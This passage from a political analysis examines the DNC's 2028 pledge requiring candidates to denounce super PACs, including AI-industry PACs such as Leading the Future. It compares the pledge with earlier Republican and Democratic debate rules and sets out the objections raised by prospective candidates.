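But the standard form would have required Bores to denounce both his largest opponent and his largest supporter, Jobs and Democracy PAC, whose policy aims he shared, or lose his place in the debates. He could probably have explained this to voters easily, and Public First had no obvious reason to stop its ads. The pledge would not have changed either side's spending, and might not have changed the result.

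### Why a denunciation has little effect on an issue-driven group

Leading the Future wanted only to defeat Bores and did not need Lasher's gratitude, so it had less reason to worry about a denunciation than donors who hope for a candidate's thanks might. It most needed to reach legislators elsewhere who were considering bills like the RAISE Act. Speaking of PACs' strategies generally, Kovacevich told Rogelberg, "They are partly about sending a signal to other politicians."

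Public denunciations might even help send that signal. A state senator in Ohio may never see an ad that runs in Manhattan, but would probably hear about it if the whole presidential field condemned its sponsor. The senator would learn that the group had spent millions against someone for writing an AI law, and that the other candidates' objections had not stopped it.

Whether the warning works depends more on what happens to the people who ignore it. Bores narrowly lost, but some other politicians who were pressured did better. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, kept promoting an AI transparency bill after the White House urged him to drop it. He criticised AI super PACs during his state Senate campaign and won. Axios concluded after the June primaries that challenging the industry was not proving "politically toxic".

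The ads give voters little reason to connect them with AI. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for the House, a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found no explicit reference to AI in the ad, only to technology investment that would help "defeat China". A Democratic version could talk about health care or abortion. Because the group's name doesn't mention AI either, voters who later learned that a candidate had denounced American Mission would not know what it wanted from Congress unless a reporter or a rival told them.

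The pledge might have more effect on ads that support a candidate. Leading the Future spent about $29.4 million on independent expenditures supporting candidates and $8.2 million opposing one, Bores. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for the network, told Axios that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". A politician who had to denounce the network publicly would be less comfortable championing its cause. But the network mainly needs votes on legislation, and a candidate who completes the DNC's form can still vote for the industry's bill the next year.

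Hostile voters may restrain these groups more than a party rule can. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI that might take their jobs. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general-election race was $5.2 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

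Public hostility is one possible reason for the retreat to safe seats. Another is that supporting likely winners is part of Fairshake's method and costs less than fighting over close races. Graham's defeat does not prove that the AI money hurt her, since Republicans did badly across the country. But Andrews's three-word nickname showed voters what the industry wanted, while the DNC's standard statement does not have to mention the industry.

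Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. He based that judgment on the ads' results, which matter to an issue-driven group in a way that a candidate's disapproval does not.

### What the groups have said about 2028

Neither Leading the Future nor Public First appears to have announced plans for the 2028 presidential primary. After Bores lost, Vlasto said Leading the Future would continue to back candidates who support a national framework for AI "with strong and smart guardrails", but he did not mention the presidential race. The network had about $20 million left in November, roughly half of what the SFA Fund spent on television for Nikki Haley in the 2024 Republican primary, though its donors could easily add more.

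Tomorrow Together, a smaller Democratic group, spent $6.5 million in the midterms on candidates who wanted more regulation of AI. In November it started an initial $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI before the 2028 presidential election, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). The group has not announced plans to buy ads for or against any presidential candidate.

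None of the AI groups appears to have commented on the DNC pledge as an organisation. Rob Flaherty, a former Harris campaign official and co-founder of Tomorrow Together, criticised the pledge, but his reported objections were about its effect on candidates, not on groups like his.

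## Exclusion from debates as a penalty

The DNC can punish a candidate who refuses to denounce a super PAC only by keeping the candidate out of its debates. It cannot impose a fine, and in most states it cannot remove a candidate from the ballot. The threat of exclusion works on candidates who need the debates. Donald Trump ignored a similar Republican condition in 2023, and in 2020 the DNC dropped a condition that Michael Bloomberg had not met.

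### The Republican loyalty pledge of 2023

In June 2023 the Republican National Committee (RNC) published its conditions for the first debate of the 2024 primary. Candidates needed at least 1 percent support in several polls and 40,000 donors. They also had to promise to support the nominee and to skip any debate the RNC had not approved.

Eight candidates signed the pledge and debated in Milwaukee on 23 August. Chris Christie, a former governor of New Jersey, said he would take it as seriously as Trump had taken the loyalty pledge he signed in September 2015. Trump abandoned that pledge the following March and faced no consequences.

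This time Trump refused to sign, saying he would not endorse some of his rivals. He easily met the polling and donor requirements and led the national polls by about 40 points. He then said he would skip the debates because voters already knew him, and an interview with him appeared online while his rivals debated in Milwaukee. He won Iowa by 30 points in January 2024 and had enough delegates for the nomination by 12 March.

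Trump would probably have skipped the debates even without the pledge, since a candidate that far ahead has little to gain from being attacked for two hours. Because he stayed away, the RNC never had to decide whether to exclude him, and party officials had urged him to attend. But he refused the party's condition and missed every debate without visible harm to his campaign.

Not everyone who signed the promise kept it, either. Mike Pence, Trump's former vice president, announced in March 2024 that he would not endorse Trump, and Christie also refused. The debates had ended by then, so the RNC could no longer penalize them by excluding them.

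The RNC also gave up control over other debates in December 2023, when it let candidates attend any they liked. CNN then held one in Iowa between Ron DeSantis and Nikki Haley. Earlier debates had helped Haley rise to second place in New Hampshire, and she too now saw little point in a debate without the front-runner. After the Iowa debate, she said she would next debate only Trump or Joe Biden, and the networks cancelled two debates in New Hampshire.

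### The DNC's thresholds in 2019 and 2020

The DNC's conditions for the 2020 primary were mostly numerical, and it raised them as the contest went on. These were the main routes to the stage, though from November 2019 candidates could also qualify with higher figures in two polls of early-voting states:

| Debate | Polling | Donors | Candidates on stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 1% in three polls, or enough donors | 65,000 | 20 |
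| September 2019 | 2% in four polls | 130,000 | 10 |
| November 2019 | 3% in four polls | 165,000 | 10 |
| December 2019 | 4% in four polls | 200,000 | 7 |
| January 2020 | 5% in four polls | 225,000 | 6 |
| 19 February 2020 | 10% in four polls, or a delegate from Iowa or New Hampshire | None | 6 |

Governor Steve Bullock of Montana entered the race late because his state's legislature was in session, and he missed the first debate. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York quit on the day of the deadline for the September debate, when it was clear she would not qualify. Senator Cory Booker failed to qualify for the December and January debates and left the race on 13 January. He said money was harder to raise because he would not be on the next debate stage.

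In December, Booker and eight other candidates, including Biden, Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, had asked the DNC to relax its debate thresholds. It refused, saying it would not change them for any one candidate.

On 31 January 2020 the DNC dropped the donor requirement for the debate in Nevada. Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, was paying for his own campaign and took no donations, so he could not have met that requirement. He qualified the day before the debate, when a poll put him at 19 percent.

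The DNC argued that a donor count made sense while candidates were building their campaigns, but that polls and delegates were better measures once people were voting. This was reasonable, and leaving out someone with nearly a fifth of the vote would have been hard to defend. But the DNC had turned down nine candidates in December, and the first person to benefit from the change in January was a billionaire. An adviser to Sanders accused the DNC of changing the rules in the middle of the game to accommodate the billionaire.

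Some of Bloomberg's other rivals wanted him on the debate stage. Senator Amy Klobuchar had said he should have to defend himself there instead of just buying ads. When he did appear, Warren attacked him over the confidentiality agreements that women at his company had signed. In a Morning Consult poll taken afterwards, his support was down by three points and his net favourability by 20. He left the race in March after spending about $1 billion and winning only American Samoa.

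Bloomberg's advertising had made him a serious contender before he took part in any debate. His first debate damaged him, so the DNC might have helped him by keeping him out.

### What a debate is worth

A place on stage helps a little-known candidate far more than a well-known one. On 27 June 2019, 18.1 million people watched Kamala Harris challenge Biden over his record on school busing. Her campaign said it raised $2 million in the next 24 hours from about 63,000 people. A CNN poll after the debate put her at 17 percent, up from 8 percent a month earlier.

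Klobuchar raised more than $2 million in the days after a February 2020 debate in New Hampshire, then finished third in the state's primary. Warren raised $2.8 million on the day she confronted Bloomberg in a debate, her campaign's best fundraising day. The next day she declined to disavow Persist PAC, so even a very good debate did not convince her she could do without a super PAC.

Most candidates had no such success in the debates. Twenty Democrats debated in June 2019, and most stayed at or below 2 percent in the polls. Harris had lost her gains by the autumn, and she left the race in December although she had qualified for that month's debate.

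Research suggests that primary debates change more minds than general-election debates. In *Do Presidential Debates Matter?* (2013), Mitchell McKinney and Benjamin Warner combined surveys taken before and after debates between 2000 and 2012. Few viewers of general-election debates changed their choice of candidate, but many viewers of primary debates did. Most participants were students who watched because researchers asked them to, so the effect may be a different size among the public. A larger effect in primaries is plausible because voters are choosing among candidates from the same party, some of whom they don't know.

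Missing a debate can also make it harder to qualify for the next one. Each of the 63,000 people who gave to Harris after the June debate could count towards a donor threshold, and her rise in the polls counted too. An excluded governor polling at 2 percent loses the audience, the donations and a chance to meet the next, higher requirement, while an excluded front-runner at 40 percent avoids an evening of criticism from nine opponents.

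The DNC's threat therefore has the most effect on candidates in the middle of the field, because those too obscure to qualify lose nothing by rejecting the pledge and those far ahead may not need the debates. This middle group also shrinks as the qualifying thresholds rise. By early 2028, when super PACs will probably be spending most heavily, the candidates who still qualify will be the ones best able to do without a debate.

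### The conditions for 2028

The DNC's twelve debates are more than it held in 2016 and match its original plan for 2020 (Griffiths, 2026, *DNC Announces 12 Debates for 2028*). In 2024 it held none, although Biden had challengers. A long series gives the party more places to withhold but makes each place less valuable, since a candidate who misses the July 2027 debate has ten more to come.

Prospective candidates influenced the debate schedule before any had entered the race. The DNC considered starting in April or May, and its chair, Ken Martin, told some Democrats that he preferred May. Merica and Arnsdorf (2026) report in *Dems to open 2028 primary debates in June after pushback* that at least three potential campaigns said they would not take part that early. The DNC settled on June, with Martin's support.

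The polling and fundraising thresholds for the first two debates are due in January 2027. They will probably be low, since there is room for 20 candidates over two nights. A super PAC's ads can help a candidate meet them, and may lift a little-known governor from 1 percent to 3 percent in the polls. The pledge lets the governor keep the debate spot those ads helped to win, as long as the governor then denounces the group on time.

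The DNC has a stricter rule for debates it does not run. Candidates may attend town halls and forums where they appear one at a time. If two or more share a stage and answer questions, even by video, the DNC will treat the event as an unsanctioned debate and bar them from its future debates. Under the published terms, this exclusion appears permanent, whereas a candidate excluded for refusing to make a denunciation can return by completing a form.

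This ban on other debates makes the pledge more effective because rivals would have to give up their own places in the DNC's programme to debate an excluded candidate elsewhere. Otherwise, a network could invite that candidate to debate two or three of them the following week. The excluded candidate could still give interviews and hold solo town halls, but could not easily debate a better-known opponent, which is what a little-known candidate needs most.

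The DNC is also using its debates to defend its primary calendar. It has chosen South Carolina to vote first, but New Hampshire law requires New Hampshire to hold the first primary. Candidates who campaign in a state that breaks the calendar can lose their debate places, and they must denounce anyone who campaigns there on their behalf. Each added condition could give another candidate a reason to skip the debates. In *The DNC Just Showed How Little Power It Has* (2026), the political commentator Chris Cillizza objects to the whole set of rules and asks what the party will do when its biggest names break them.

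### What prospective candidates object to

Otterbein reports that most of the likely candidates had expected to rely on super PACs to promote themselves and attack one another. Several Democrats close to past or future campaigns quickly criticized the pledge, though some of their reasons conflicted.

One complaint is that the pledge lacks force. Political Wire's *Should the DNC Ban Super PACs?* (2026) reports that Dan Pfeiffer, a former adviser to Barack Obama, doubts that the DNC has worked out how the pledge would operate in practice. Catalini (2026) reports in *Democrats announce 2028 presidential primary debate plans* that Martin himself conceded in a television interview that "this is a hard thing". The pledge has some force against candidates because the DNC can exclude one who will not complete the form, but completing it is so easy that the DNC may never have to exclude anyone.

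Rahm Emanuel, a former Chicago mayor and possible candidate, was among the Democrats who asked whether candidates could safely reject super PACs when nothing stops such groups from attacking them, according to *Democrats Worried DNC's Super PAC Pledge Could Leave Candidates Defenseless* (Chastain, 2026). Rob Flaherty, the former Harris campaign official, also warned that negative spending could leave candidates outgunned, Greenwood reports.

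Under the pledge's terms, signing makes a candidate more vulnerable to outside attacks only if denouncing friendly spending scares off the donors behind it. Suppose a super PAC spends $8 million attacking a candidate who has signed. A friendly group can still spend $8 million in reply, and the candidate only has to denounce that spending. A candidate who refuses to sign faces the same attacks, is excluded from the debates and cannot file a complaint about the ads.

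Candidates who sign the pledge sincerely do face the danger Emanuel described. If such a candidate privately asks supporters not to fund a super PAC and they agree, nobody may be left to answer the attacks. A rival who signs but lets donors know the pledge is a formality keeps super PAC support. The pledge therefore hurts sincere candidates more than insincere ones, and the DNC has no way to tell them apart.

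Flaherty's objection about rich candidates is harder to answer. The pledge doesn't limit a candidate's own money, while the Arizona draft would have capped it at $15,000. A billionaire like Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois could run without a super PAC and have nothing to denounce. A donor threshold would do little to restrain such a candidate. In 2023 Doug Burgum, then governor of North Dakota, offered $20 gift cards to people who gave his campaign $1. At that price, the 40,000 donors the RNC required would have cost him $800,000. Merica and Arnsdorf add that the donor rules of 2020 led campaigns to spend as much on finding donors as they took in, which is a heavier burden for a candidate who isn't rich.

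In early December, Kentucky Governor Andy Beshear urged the DNC to rethink the pledge because it could put governors at a disadvantage against opponents with millions of dollars in federal accounts, according to Political Wire's *Beshear Calls for Changing DNC Campaign Finance Pledge* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly, for example, has $26 million, and matching that would take maximum primary donations from 7,429 people.

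Kelly would have that advantage under any rules, and a super PAC could still spend $26 million on Beshear after he denounced it. His argument that the pledge hurts governors more than senators depends on donors taking the denunciation seriously and giving less to outside groups. If they ignore it, governors lose very little and the critics who call the pledge toothless are right. Beshear has a stronger case against the ban on joint fundraising agreements, because that part of the pledge does stop candidates from raising money that way. The ban also applies to senators, but they can fall back on what they have already raised.

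Beshear described "active negotiations with the DNC" over the pledge but did not say whether he would sign it. Other likely candidates have little reason to commit yet. None had officially entered the race when the DNC announced its rules, and Gavin Newsom has said he will decide in January whether to run.

*What are Democrats planning for their 2028 primaries?* (Klawans, 2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that several candidates in the 2020 Democratic primary informally agreed to reject super PACs, but Biden never joined them and the agreement fell apart. Making the pledge a condition of debating puts more pressure on a candidate in Biden's position than an informal agreement does. But in October 2019 he was leading most national polls and short of money, so he might have found a super PAC more useful than a debate.

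### If a leading candidate refuses

Suppose a Democrat with 35 percent in the polls rejects the pledge three weeks before the first debate in June 2027. Rahmanan thinks the DNC could be accused of favouring candidates who already oppose super PACs if it enforces the rule, but that the pledge could become a formality if it backs down.

Excluding a front-runner would preserve the rule for everyone else but weaken the debates somewhat. Without Trump, the Republican audience fell from 12.8 million in August 2023 to about 4 million in December. His absence explains only part of that drop, because the December debate was on a much smaller network and the Democratic audience also fell in 2019, to about 6 million in December, with all the leading candidates present. Networks would still want the front-runner on stage, as would opponents who had planned to attack that candidate there. Some of them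 might ask the DNC to relent, as Klobuchar wanted Bloomberg let in. If the excluded candidate won the nomination, few candidates would fear the same penalty in 2032.

Exempting one candidate would do more damage. Candidates who had already denounced groups that were helping them would have done so for nothing, and could reasonably refuse to do it again. The exemption could also put the host network in breach of the FEC's rule requiring objective criteria for choosing debaters.

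The DNC could instead soften the pledge for everyone, as it did with the donor requirement in 2020. It has reserved the right to adjust the debate process as the race develops. It might let candidates write their own statements, or require them to denounce only groups that support them and not those that attack a rival. But if the DNC made the change because one front-runner refused to sign, the others would learn that they could bargain too.

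The DNC would have a much harder time enforcing the pledge if two or three leading candidates refused it together. The ban on unsanctioned debates would no longer deter them, because the penalty is exclusion from DNC debates and they would already be excluded. A network could invite them to debate one another and would probably draw a larger audience than the DNC's own event. Candidates who had signed would then have to choose between the DNC's debate and the one with the front-runners.

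No Democratic candidate is likely to start with a lead like Trump's, and the pledge asks for much less than a promise to endorse a rival, so most candidates will probably sign. A strong candidate who resists is more likely to sign, decline to denounce a particular group, miss one debate, and complete the form in time for the next. Missing that debate would be the whole penalty, even if the DNC enforced its rule strictly.

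The DNC can change the pledge's terms most easily before it publishes the thresholds in January 2027, while no candidate has to denounce anything. Once it has upheld a complaint, any change will look like a favour to the candidate who has to respond.
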